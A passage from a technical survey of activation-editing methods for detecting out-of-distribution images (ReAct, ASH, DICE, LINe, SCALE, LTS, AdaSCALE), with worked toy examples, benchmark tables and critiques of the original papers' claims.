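The energy score depends on the logits, so lowering activations helps only if it lowers the logits. Sun and colleagues start by supposing that clipping lowers every unit's average activation by δ more on OOD images than on ID images. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its average falls by an extra δ times the sum of that class's weights. If every class's weights have a positive sum, every average logit falls further on OOD images.

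Trained weights need not have positive sums. Sun and colleagues point out that adding a constant k to every weight can make the sums positive without changing the network's probabilities. This works because the change adds the same amount, k times the sum of the activations, to every logit. But it also adds that amount to the energy score, so the modified network is a different detector.

In the six-unit example, the activations of **u** and **v** both sum to 10, so adding 1 to every weight raises both energy scores by 10 without changing the gap between them. After clipping at c = 3, the activations of **v** sum to only 6. Adding 1 to every weight then raises the energy score of **v** by 6 and that of **u** by 10, so the lead of **u** grows from 2 to 6. This agrees with the ReAct paper's report that adding a positive constant to the weights and then applying ReAct improves detection. The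 paper's main experiments used the original weights, for which this argument doesn't guarantee an improvement.

The assumption that δ is equal for all units is harder to reconcile with the observation behind ReAct that a few units are far more active than the rest. Clipping mainly lowers those few, so its effect on a logit depends on their particular weights. In the example, unit 1 has a weight of 1 for class A, so clipping it lowers that logit by 4, but if the weight were −1, clipping would raise the logit by 4. ReAct works best when the overactive units have positive weights for the predicted class, which is also when they inflate the score most. The argument also holds only if clipping reduces OOD activations more than ID activations, and some OOD sets have weaker activations than the ID data.

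Without any assumption about distributions, clipping prevents the unlimited growth of logit scores that follows from the theorem of Hein and colleagues. With ReAct, each penultimate activation of a ResNet lies between 0 and c, so no logit can exceed c times the sum of its class's positive weights, plus the class's bias. The energy score therefore has an upper limit too. That limit may still be higher than the score of an ordinary ID image, so an input far from the training data can still pass the threshold.

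### Does batch normalisation cause the large activations?

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation at least partly causes the unusual activations, because it normalises OOD images with statistics stored from the training images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the training images, but a mean of 4 on a set of OOD images. Before the learned scale and shift, the layer turns a value of 4 into (4 − 2)/0.5 = 4, which is four standard deviations above the training mean. If the layer used the OOD images' statistics, the same value would become 0.

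To test this idea, they re-estimated the statistics on a batch of OOD images and used them to normalise those images. The sharp peaks disappeared, and the unit means on iNaturalist became almost constant, as on ImageNet. Detection also improved:

| OOD set | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, with ReAct | AUROC, with OOD statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95% | 96.22% | 99.59% |
| SUN | 85.89% | 94.20% | 99.09% |
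| Places | 82.86% | 91.58% | 98.32% |
| Textures | 85.99% | 89.80% | 91.43% |

The labels for SUN and Places appear swapped in the original version of this table. Its energy and ReAct results for "SUN" match the paper's main results for Places, and vice versa. The table above follows the main results and assumes that the figures in its last column were mislabeled in the same way. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), the first author's thesis, repeats the apparent swap.

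The experiment shows that changing the normalisation statistics is enough to remove the large activations. It is weaker evidence about detection, because it uses different statistics for ID and OOD images, which could itself make the two groups easier to separate. It also can't serve as a practical detector for single images, because choosing the statistics requires knowing whether the image is OOD.

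Sun and colleagues call the result an upper bound on ReAct's performance but don't prove it. It is not a limit on activation editing in general, since ASH-S, which prunes and rescales activations, reaches 97.87% on Textures in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, compared with the 91.43% in the table.

The use of batch statistics to find unfamiliar inputs predates ReAct. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) applies it to generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. The paper compares the usual practice of normalising using statistics from the whole training set with normalising using statistics from a single batch.

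If stored statistics were the whole cause, networks without them should not have the problem. Sun and colleagues therefore examined two alternatives. Group normalisation computes its mean and standard deviation from the image being processed, over groups of channels. Weight normalisation rescales the network's weights and uses no statistics of the activations. They report that both kinds of network still have more erratic activations on OOD images, though they show a plot only for weight normalisation. ReAct also helps both:

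| Normalisation | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, with ReAct | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41% | 31.43% | 86.17% | 92.95% |
| Group | 66.28% | 51.58% | 85.38% | 87.48% |
| Weight | 50.34% | 26.80% | 87.62% | 93.76% |

Mismatched batch statistics therefore can't be the only cause. With weight normalisation, ReAct lowers FPR95 by 23.54 points, nearly as much as with batch normalisation. With group normalisation the benefit is smaller, and AUROC on Textures falls from 83.22% to 81.76%. Replacing batch normalisation doesn't reliably improve the energy score, whose FPR95 is lower with weight normalisation but higher with group normalisation.

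*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) later found, under different training conditions, that networks with group normalisation and standardised weights detect OOD inputs better than networks with batch normalisation, by 4.37 percentage points. The networks also differ in how they treat weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding batch normalisation's stored statistics.

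## Removing small activations: ASH and the pruning of weights

ASH, short for activation shaping, keeps an image's largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which is nearly the reverse of what ReAct does. In the six-unit example, ASH always keeps the overactive unit 1 of **v**, so any correction has to come from what it does after pruning.

### Three versions of ASH

Djurisic and colleagues introduced three versions, which all begin with the same step. The detector finds the p-th percentile of the image's own penultimate activations and sets everything below it to zero. With p = 90 on ResNet-50, about 205 of the 2,048 units keep a value. The versions differ in how they treat these survivors:

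- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to one constant, the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the number of units kept.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(sum before pruning / sum after pruning).

Keeping the top two units in the six-unit example gives these results:

| Method | **u** after the edit | **v** after the edit | Energy score of **u** | Energy score of **v** |
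|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | (7, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ASH-P | (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (7, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| ASH-S | (15.9, 15.9, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (21.3, 6.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 31.8 | 27.3 |

Pruning alone increases the unfamiliar input's lead from 2 to 3, because it lowers the class A logit of **u** by 2 but that of **v** by only 1. ASH-B produces a tie because both inputs have a total activation of 10. ASH-S ranks the two correctly because **u** loses more of its total to pruning and so gets a larger scaling factor, exp(10/6) or 5.29, compared with exp(10/9) or 3.04 for **v**. ASH-S therefore gives a larger factor to images whose activation is spread over many units.

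In a summary table, Guglielmo and Masana define the constant in ASH-B differently, as the average of only the surviving activations. In the example, this constant would be 3 for **u** and 4.5 for **v**, which gives the same wrong order as ASH-P. They say they followed the original implementations in their experiments, so the table's formula is probably a mistake.

### Results on ImageNet

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S have much lower FPR95 than ASH-P:

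| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| ASH-P, p = 60 | 44.57% | 52.88% | 61.79% | 42.06% | 50.32% | 89.04% |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 14.21% | 22.08% | 33.45% | 21.17% | 22.73% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S, p = 90 | 11.49% | 27.98% | 39.78% | 11.93% | 22.80% | 95.12% |

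ASH-P lowers the average FPR95 by about 8 points, while ASH-B and ASH-S each lower it by almost 36. Most of the benefit therefore comes from changing the activations that remain after pruning. ASH-B and ASH-S have nearly the same average, but ASH-S is better on textures and ASH-B is better on both scene collections.

The exponential in ASH-S also improves detection. Djurisic and colleagues tried multiplying the remaining activations by the plain ratio of the two sums, which restores the total activation to its value before pruning. Average FPR95 was 36.72%, compared with 22.80% for the exponential version. In the six-unit example, the plain ratio gives a tie at 10, as ASH-B does. Xu and colleagues later argued that all of the benefit comes from scaling and that pruning hurts performance.

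On OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets, Guglielmo and Masana found the same ranking of the ASH variants but smaller gains. With ResNet-50, ASH-P has an average AUROC of 85.44% and ASH-B 88.75%, both above the energy score and below ASH-S. The choice of network matters more than the choice of variant. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) tested ASH on eight ImageNet networks, and ASH improved on the energy score's near-OOD AUROC with only three of them: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-50.

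Adding ReAct to ASH-S worsens its FPR95 on ImageNet from 22.80% to 24.88%. Djurisic and colleagues present the combination as an improvement on ReAct, which alone has an FPR95 of 31.43%. ReAct's clipping reduces the large activations that ASH-S relies on, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is why the combination does worse than ASH-S alone.

### Per-image and global thresholds

ReAct uses one ceiling for every image, while ASH computes a new threshold for each. To test whether this difference matters, Djurisic and colleagues also ran ASH with a global threshold, the p-th percentile of the activations over all training images. The table shows average FPR95 on the four ImageNet sets.

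| p | ASH-S, per image | ASH-S, global | ASH-B, per image | ASH-B, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 31.64% | 64.68% | 22.39% | 60.19% |
| 80 | 26.59% | 60.84% | 24.04% | 53.63% |
| 90 | 22.80% | 54.74% | 27.58% | 48.25% |
| 95 | 25.97% | 49.94% | 32.64% | 44.38% |
| 99 | 40.49% | 44.24% | 45.43% | 41.70% |

With a global threshold, ASH-S is barely better than the energy score alone at p = 90, and both ASH-S and ASH-B are worse than it at p = 70. The paper states that a per-image threshold always works better, but at p = 99 the global threshold gives ASH-B a lower FPR95 and both versions a slightly higher AUROC.

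A per-image threshold keeps the same number of units in every image, whereas a global one keeps more units in images with many strong activations, which may explain the damage. In the six-unit example, a global threshold of 1.5 keeps three units in **u** and two in **v**. Pruning now removes less of **u**, so its ASH-S factor drops from 5.29 to 3.49 and its lead over **v** shrinks from 4.4 to 0.6. A familiar image with many strong features would lose part of its lead in the same way.

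A similar explanation applies to ASH-B, which sets each of the n units it keeps to s/n, where s is the total activation. The logit of a class is then s times the average of that class's weights over the kept units, plus the constant b. Keeping more units adds weaker ones, which probably have less to do with the predicted class and so lower its average weight.

### Random values

ASH-B discards the relative sizes of the remaining activations and still works about as well as ASH-S. Djurisic and colleagues also tested a more extreme version, ASH-RAND, which replaces each remaining activation with a random number between 0 and 10. At p = 65, its average FPR95 is 45.37% and its AUROC is 90.80%, both better than the energy score without editing. The network still classifies 72.16% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the unedited network.

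After this edit, the only information left about the image is which units were strongest. The random values average 5, so a class's average logit is five times the sum of its weights over those units, plus b. That sum is large only if many of the strongest units support the same class. Much of the signal must therefore lie in which units are strongest, regardless of how strong they are.

The input (7, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0) shows how the list can separate two images. Its logits are 8 and 2, the same as those of **u**, so no score computed from the unedited logits can separate the two. But its two strongest units are 1 and 4, which support different classes. ASH-B sets both to 5, so both logits are 5 and the energy score is 5.7. For **u**, whose two strongest units both support class A, the score is 10.0.

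The signal doesn't come only from which units survive pruning, since ASH-B has half the FPR95 of ASH-RAND at the same p. Unlike ASH-B, ASH-RAND discards the image's total activation and adds noise. Setting every surviving activation in every image to the same fixed constant would separate these two effects.

The noise probably accounts for some of the gap, because random values average out less when fewer units remain. At p = 90, where the number of remaining units falls from about 717 to 205, ASH-RAND's FPR95 rises to 59.35%. This is slightly worse than the energy score alone, although ASH-RAND's AUROC is still better. ASH-B's FPR95 rises by only about 5 points over the same range.

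The experiment also doesn't explain why the units most strongly activated by a familiar image support a single class more consistently than those activated by an unfamiliar one. Djurisic and colleagues conjecture that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning removes them. Redundancy would explain why classification survives the pruning, but not why the remaining units separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Djurisic and colleagues invite other researchers to propose explanations.

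### Pruning weights: DICE

A unit affects a logit through the product of its activation and a weight, so a detector can also prune the weights. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, who had both worked on ReAct, do this in three steps:

1. For each unit and each class, multiply the activation by the weight and average the product over the training images. This is the unit's average contribution to that class's logit.
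2. Rank the contributions of all unit–class pairs together, and set the weights with the lowest contributions to zero.
3. Compute the energy score with the remaining weights. The original weights still supply the class label.

Unlike ASH, which chooses new units for each image, DICE prunes the same weights for all images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and Li removed 70% of the roughly two million weights in the last layer, a share they chose using images of pure noise. Average FPR95 fell from 58.41% to 34.75%, and combining DICE with ReAct lowered it to 27.25%. Adding DICE to ReAct reduced FPR95 on textures from 47.30% to 28.07% but raised it slightly on both scene collections.

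Removing the first 10% of weights gives most of the gain, lowering FPR95 to 40.25%. Removing 30%, 50% or 70% gives almost identical results, about 34.7%. Removing 90% raises FPR95 back to 40.10%, and removing 99% raises it to 75.79%.

Sun and Li call the pruned weights unimportant, but that doesn't fit the first 10% removed. A ResNet's penultimate activations are never negative, so a contribution has the same sign as its weight. The lowest contributions therefore come from negative weights on units that are often active, which normally lower a class's score the most. Weights that contribute almost nothing come later in the ranking, and removing them changes little. Pruning by size supports this reading, since it keeps large negative weights and, at the same 70%, lowers FPR95 only to 52.81%.

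Sun and Li explain the improvement by variance. A logit is a sum of contributions, and if these are independent, its variance is the sum of their variances:

variance removed = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₜ²

where σ₁² to σₜ² are the variances of the t contributions that pruning removes. OOD scores with less spread overlap less with ID scores, provided the means stay apart. For correlated contributions the formula gains covariance terms. On house numbers, with a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the variance still decreased for the one class they examined. On CIFAR-100, they also found that pruning slightly widened the gap between the average maximum logits of ID and OOD images.

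The variance formula can't be the whole explanation, because under the same assumption it holds whichever contributions are removed. Sun and Li also tried removing whole units, those with the smallest weights overall. The formula predicts lower variance here too, yet FPR95 rose to 90.80%. Performance therefore depends on which contributions are removed, and the variance argument gives no way to choose them.

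Later tests reproduced DICE's gains less well than ASH's. On OpenOOD with the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an average AUROC of 83.80% for DICE, against 84.03% for the energy score alone. The near-OOD sets may explain part of the difference from the original results, but ASH-S kept an advantage of more than 5 points on the same sets.

Weights and units can also be ranked by how sensitive the network is to them, rather than by their average contribution. In *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen et al. (2023) measure this sensitivity by averaging gradients over the training images. They then remove the weights and units whose sensitivity is either near zero or exceptionally large.

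### Pruning and clipping together: LINe

*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) combines ReAct's clipping with pruning of both units and weights. The unmodified network first predicts a class. The detector then zeroes the units that contribute least to that class, clips the remaining activations at a ceiling, and applies the last layer with its least useful weights removed. Unlike DICE, which has one set of pruned weights, LINe has a separate set for each predicted class.

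Ahn and colleagues rank the units by their Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, taken over all combinations of the other units. This is too slow to compute for a large network, so they approximate it by the absolute value of the activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In the last layer, the gradient of a logit is the weight, so their measure is the absolute value of the weight times the activation, the same product that DICE averages. The two rankings are therefore related, but taking the absolute value means that a unit that counts strongly against a class also ranks as important to it.

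On the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINe has an average FPR95 of 20.70%. Ahn and colleagues also measured what happens without some of its parts:

| Parts in use | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| none (energy score) | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| both kinds of pruning | 44.88% | 89.14% |
| clipping | 35.40% | 91.86% |
| clipping and unit pruning | 26.88% | 93.77% |
| clipping and weight pruning | 23.19% | 94.57% |
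| all three | 20.70% | 95.03% |

Clipping contributes the most, but pruning allows a lower ceiling. A ceiling of 0.50 raised FPR95 to 74.62% with ReAct alone, whereas LINe, which also prunes, has an FPR95 of 23.43% at a ceiling of 0.4 and 41.18% at 0.1. A low ceiling gives all active units about the same activation, which is probably less harmful once pruning has removed the most misleading units and weights.

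LINe's FPR95 is about 2 points lower than that of ASH-B and ASH-S, but its AUROC is no higher. The FPR95 advantage also depends on a single combination of settings, the best of 25 combinations of pruning levels that Ahn and colleagues tried on the OOD test sets. It removes 10% of units and 10% of weights. The second-best combination has an FPR95 of 24.36%, and raising the share of weights removed from 10% to 30% brings it to 28.43%. Because the results are so uneven, the best one may be partly due to chance. LINe's advantage over ASH-S is larger on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, where its FPR95 is 35.67% compared with 41.40%.

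Ahn and colleagues interpret clipping as counting familiar features. In their ResNet-50, most penultimate-layer units are active for ImageNet images, and fewer are active for textures and iNaturalist images. If every active unit contributes a similar amount, an image with fewer active units gets a lower score. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with pruning, which removes noise but also leaves fewer units to count. Counting can't explain ASH-B in the same way, because ASH-B normally keeps the same number of units for every image.

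## Rescaling the activations: SCALE and its successors

ASH-S prunes an image's small activations and multiplies the rest by exp(r). Xu and colleagues kept the multiplication and dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, has four steps:

1. Add up all of the image's penultimate activations to get Q.
2. Find the p-th percentile of those activations, and add up the ones above it to get Qp.
3. Compute r = Q/Qp and multiply every activation by exp(r).
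4. Run the last layer on the result and compute the energy score.

As in ASH-S, r is larger when the activation is spread over many units. In the six-unit example, with the top two units in Qp, the factors are again 5.29 for the familiar input **u** and 3.04 for the unfamiliar input **v**. They now multiply the full logits of 8 and 10 instead of the pruned logits of 6 and 9. The energy scores become 42.4 and 30.4, so **u** scores 12.0 higher than **v**, compared with 4.4 higher under ASH-S.

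The result depends on how many units go into Qp:

| Units in Qp | r of **u** | r of **v** | Score of **u** | Score of **v** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.43 | 224.3 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 42.4 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 24.3 | 27.2 |

With four units, Qp contains nearly all the activation of both inputs, so the two factors are too similar to correct the order.

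### The predicted class

If the constants b in the last layer are zero, multiplying the activations by exp(r) multiplies every logit by exp(r). The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class doesn't change. ReAct and ASH can change it because they alter the proportions between activations.

When the constants b are not zero, scaling can change the predicted class, because it multiplies W**a** but not b. Suppose W**a** is 3.0 for class A and 2.9 for class B, and the constants are 0 and 0.2. The network predicts B, with logits of 3.0 and 3.1. If a detector triples the activations, the logits become 9.0 and 8.9, and the prediction switches to A. This can happen only when two classes are nearly tied, and it is probably rare. Xu and colleagues report 76.18% accuracy on ImageNet both with and without SCALE.

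### Why the largest logit dominates the score

Write s for the factor exp(r), L for the largest logit before scaling, and d₂, d₃, … for the gaps between L and the other logits. With zero constants, the energy score after scaling is:

energy score = sL + log(1 + exp(−s d₂) + exp(−s d₃) + …)

As s grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks towards zero. With logits of 8, 7 and 6, the energy score is 8.41 without scaling, and the largest logit accounts for 95.2% of it. With s = 3, the score rises to 24.05 and the largest logit's share rises to 99.8%.

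Kim and colleagues prove that if the constants are zero and a single class has the largest logit, which is positive, that logit's share of the energy score never falls as r increases, and it tends to 1. On ResNet-50, the average share is already above 90% before scaling, and scaling raises it to 100.0% for ID images and 99.9% for OOD images.

SCALE therefore ranks images almost exactly by exp(r) × L, or equivalently by r + log L, since taking logarithms doesn't change the order. For **u** the sum is 1.67 + 2.08 = 3.75, and for **v** it is 1.11 + 2.30 = 3.41. The detector in effect adds together how widely the activation is spread and how strongly the image matches its predicted class. Regmi similarly attributes the success of scaling methods to combining activation patterns with logits. The factor exp(r) has to differ between images, since a constant factor would leave the ranking by L unchanged.

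### SCALE's proposition

For SCALE to help, r should usually be larger for ID images than for OOD images. Xu and colleagues derive this by assuming that each activation follows a rectified Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ before the ReLU, and that μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images. Their proposition states that, for some range of percentiles p, the largest activations then make up a smaller share of the total for ID images. Since r is the inverse of this share, it is larger for ID images.

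The share has a simple formula if the layer has many units. Let g = μ/σ, write p as a fraction, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The average of a standard normal variable above z is C = φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)). Then the average activation is σ(gΦ(g) + φ(g)), the average of the activations above the percentile is σ(g + C), and

Qp/Q = (1 − p)(g + C) / (gΦ(g) + φ(g))

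The standard deviation cancels out, so only p and the ratio g matter. At p = 0.85, C is 1.55. If g is 1.5 for ID images and 1.0 for OOD images, the largest 15% of activations hold 30% of the total for ID images and 35% for OOD images. The value of r is then 3.34 for ID images and 2.83 for OOD images, and the corresponding factors are 28.2 and 16.9.

In their proof, Xu and colleagues drop the term φ(g) and replace 1/(1 + C/g) with 1 − C/g. The second approximation is accurate only when C/g is small. The OOD images in the example above have C/g = 1.55, so it gives −0.55 instead of 0.39. The exact formula still leads to the same conclusion, because its derivative with respect to g is negative whenever C is larger than φ(g)/Φ(g), and this is true whenever the percentile threshold is above zero.

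The proposition gives a sufficient condition, but Xu and colleagues don't show that it is necessary. It is also necessary under the exact Gaussian formula, but real activations have longer tails, and a difference in tail shape can change r even if μ/σ is equal for both groups. The proposition also doesn't establish that OOD images have the lower ratio, which depends on the network and the OOD set. Xu and colleagues support that assumption with plots of activation statistics.

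### Does pruning hurt?

Xu and colleagues argue from the proposition that pruning brings the scores of ID and OOD images closer together, while scaling moves them apart. Pruning removes the fraction 1 − Qp/Q of the total activation. In the Gaussian example this is 70% for ID images and 65% for OOD images, so pruning lowers ID scores more. Scaling increases the activations by a larger factor for ID images.

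The argument about pruning assumes that a logit falls in proportion to the total activation. But small activations may contribute less than their share to the predicted class, and pruning them would then do less damage. When Xu and colleagues tested pruning alone, AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more. However, ASH-P, which also only prunes, improved on the energy score in both the ASH paper and Guglielmo and Masana's tests.

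The case against pruning is stronger when the detector also scales, because SCALE differs from ASH-S only in leaving out the pruning. Xu and colleagues compared the two on ResNet-50 for ImageNet and on DenseNet-101 for CIFAR:

| Test | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ASH-S | FPR95, SCALE | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ASH-S | AUROC, SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, older suite | 58.41% | 22.80% | 20.05% | 86.17% | 95.12% | 95.71% |
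| ImageNet, OpenOOD near-OOD | 68.56% | 62.03% | 59.76% | 75.89% | 79.63% | 81.36% |
| ImageNet, OpenOOD far-OOD | 38.40% | 16.86% | 16.53% | 89.47% | 96.47% | 96.53% |
| CIFAR-10, six sets | 26.55% | 15.05% | 12.57% | 94.57% | 96.61% | 97.27% |
| CIFAR-100, six sets | 68.45% | 41.40% | 38.99% | 81.19% | 90.02% | 90.74% |

SCALE has the better average in every row. Its largest AUROC gain over ASH-S on a single ImageNet set is on SSB-Hard (77.35% compared with 74.72%). In Xu and colleagues' tables, ASH-S has the lower FPR95 on Textures, both in the older suite (11.93% compared with 12.93%) and in OpenOOD (10.90% compared with 11.90%). This contradicts their statement that SCALE beats ASH-S on all datasets.

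The rows for the two ImageNet suites probably use different definitions of FPR95. For the energy score on iNaturalist, the same paper reports an FPR95 of 55.72% in the older suite and 31.33% in OpenOOD, although the AUROCs are almost equal (89.95% and 90.63%). The OpenOOD figures also match those of Guglielmo and Masana, who very likely counted OOD as the positive class.

Xu and colleagues also used the factor in training. Their method, ISH, fine-tunes the network for ten epochs and multiplies each training image's activations by its factor when computing the gradient of the last layer's weights. Images with widely spread activation therefore influence those weights more. With SCALE as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.36% to 84.01%. Ten epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.67%, so the weighting accounts for about half of the gain.

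### Why SCALE works best at p = 85

SCALE's AUROC on OpenOOD increases up to p = 85 and then falls. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to C, which they say decreases at high percentiles. But C is the average of a standard normal variable above a threshold, so it always increases with the threshold, from 1.55 at p = 85 to 2.06 at p = 95 and 2.67 at p = 99. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why high percentiles work less well.

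They also suggest that the estimate becomes unreliable because few units are left in Qp. At p = 95, Qp contains only about 102 of ResNet-50's 2,048 units. However, a later method that multiplies by a power of r instead of an exponential works best at p = 95, so the exponential may be at least part of the problem.

### Four successors

Later methods keep the idea of a separate factor for each image, or apply SCALE to a richer set of activations:

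- In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) multiply the logits by r². They call the method LTS.
- AdaSCALE, by Regmi, chooses a different percentile for each image.
- Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, compute a factor from the feature maps that the network averages to produce the penultimate activations.
- Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, use the same feature maps to change the activations themselves.

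The table compares each method with SCALE on ResNet-50, using the SCALE results from the same paper.

| Method and OOD sets | FPR95, SCALE | FPR95, successor | AUROC, SCALE | AUROC, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS, older suite | 20.05% | 19.92% | 95.71% | 95.77% |
| AdaSCALE, three near-OOD sets | 67.76% | 58.98% | 74.20% | 78.98% |
| AdaSCALE, four far-OOD sets | 21.44% | 17.84% | 95.39% | 96.14% |
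| Catalyst with ReAct, older suite | 21.89% | 17.02% | 95.32% | 96.18% |
| DAVIS with SCALE, five far-OOD sets | 24.76% | 22.80% | 94.71% | 95.03% |

### LTS: scaling the logits

LTS divides the sum of all the penultimate activations by the sum of the largest 5%, squares the ratio, and multiplies the logits by the result. The detection score is the energy score of the scaled logits. In the six-unit example, using the top two units in place of the largest 5%, the factors are 2.78 for **u** and 1.23 for **v**, and the scores are 22.2 and 12.3.

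LTS scales the logits after the last layer has added its biases, so it never changes the predicted class. It needs no training data and adds little computation beyond finding the largest activations and summing them.

The square also affects how much weight the factor gets. SCALE ranks images by r + log L, while LTS ranks them by approximately 2 log r + log L. In the Gaussian example from above, the two versions behave very differently as p increases:

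| p | r, ID | r, OOD | Ratio of SCALE factors, ID to OOD | Ratio of LTS factors, ID to OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.34 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| 95 | 8.58 | 7.07 | 4.53 | 1.47 |

Raising p from 85 to 95 greatly increases the influence of r when the method uses the exponential, and random variation in r between images can then obscure the information in the logit. With the square, the same change hardly affects the balance between r and the logit. This fits the best settings the two papers report. Djurisic and colleagues found that the largest 5% of activations (p = 95) worked best on five ImageNet networks and on DenseNets trained on three datasets.

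On ResNet-50, the choice between square and exponential makes almost no difference at each method's best setting. LTS is slightly better than SCALE on the older suite and slightly worse on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, where its FPR95 is 16.88% and SCALE's is 16.53%. The difference is much larger on MobileNetV2, where LTS has an average FPR95 of 32.65% and an AUROC of 92.85%, compared with 38.04% and 90.81% for SCALE. Textures is again an exception, as SCALE has the lower FPR95 there on both networks.

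Djurisic and colleagues also combined LTS with ReAct, computing r before clipping the activations. On ResNet-50, clipping adds almost nothing to LTS: FPR95 is 19.74% for the combination and 19.92% for LTS alone. They present the combination as an improvement to ReAct, which has an FPR95 of 30.72% on the same network. On MobileNetV2, the combination has an FPR95 of 33.57%, slightly worse than LTS alone.

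### AdaSCALE: a percentile for each image

SCALE and LTS use the same p for every image. Regmi observed that a small change to an OOD image tends to shift its strongest activations more than the same change shifts those of an ID image. AdaSCALE measures this shift and uses it to set p:

1. Run the image through the network, and compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to every pixel value.
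2. Pick the 5% of pixel values with the smallest gradients, and move each by 0.5 in the direction of its gradient.
3. Run the changed image through the network, and add up the absolute changes in the 1% of units that were strongest for the original image.
4. Multiply this sum by 10, and add a correction: the sum of the new activations, with negative values set to zero, over the 5% of units that were strongest originally.
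5. Find F, the share of ID validation images whose result is no higher than this one.
6. Set p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), and compute r with that percentile.

One version, AdaSCALE-A, then multiplies the activations by exp(r), as SCALE does. The other, AdaSCALE-L, multiplies the logits by r², as LTS does. The AdaSCALE results in the table of successors are for AdaSCALE-A.

If the limits are 60 and 90, an image that is less stable than 80% of the ID validation images has F = 0.8 and gets p = 66, while an image with F = 0.2 gets p = 84. A lower percentile includes more activations in Qp, which makes r smaller. Images whose instability suggests they are unfamiliar therefore get a smaller factor.

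The shift is a weak detector on its own. On ResNet-50, its AUROC is 72.32% for near-OOD sets and 68.13% for far-OOD sets. Using the shift to set the percentile, without the correction in step 4, gives AUROCs of 78.14% and 95.73%. Adding the correction raises these only slightly on ResNet-50 but helps more on other networks. Over eight ImageNet networks, it lowers average FPR95 from 68.90% to 61.17% on near-OOD sets and from 42.63% to 30.11% on far-OOD sets.

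Experiments support the correction, but it isn't clear why it helps. The sum it adds is usually larger for ID images, which makes them look more unfamiliar. Regmi justifies it as protection against an OOD image whose large shift produces a very large factor, but in AdaSCALE a large shift lowers the percentile, which reduces the factor.

AdaSCALE's main advantage is that it works on more kinds of network. Averaged over the eight networks, it has the following results:

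| Method | FPR95, near-OOD | AUROC, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 76.71% | 70.42% | 50.56% | 84.06% |
| LTS | 75.76% | 73.93% | 47.33% | 84.51% |
| AdaSCALE-A | 61.17% | 80.50% | 30.11% | 92.73% |

These near-OOD averages look worse than those of Xu and colleagues partly because Regmi adds a third set, ImageNet-O, to SSB-Hard and NINCO. ImageNet-O is especially hard for ResNet-50. *DAVIS* reports that the energy score has an AUROC of 41.79% on it, which is below chance.

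The improvement on CIFAR is smaller. Averaged over two networks trained on CIFAR-10, AdaSCALE-A has a near-OOD AUROC of 90.31%, compared with 89.20% for SCALE and 89.37% for the energy score. Its near-OOD FPR95 is 43.07%, almost the same as the 43.18% for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, blurring the test images reduces AdaSCALE-A's advantage over SCALE in near-OOD FPR95 from 8.8 to 5.2 points. All of these methods do badly when the benchmark counts altered versions of ID images, such as corrupted photographs, as ID. AdaSCALE-A's average near-OOD AUROC is then 55.03%, and SCALE's is 52.27%.

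AdaSCALE needs more computation than the other methods in this family because it uses a gradient and a second pass through the network. Regmi reports a latency 2.91 times that of SCALE. Choosing the pixels at random works about as well and reduces the latency to 1.56 times that of SCALE, while changing the most influential pixels makes detection worse. The method also needs some ID images to compute F, but ten are nearly enough. Near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50 is 78.52% with ten images and 78.98% with 5,000.

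It also has more settings to choose. Regmi fixed five of them on ResNet-50 with OpenOOD's automatic search, then tuned p_min and p_max for each network. Keeping p_min at 60 everywhere and tuning only p_max lowered the average near-OOD AUROC from 80.50% to 79.72%.

### Catalyst: a factor from the feature maps

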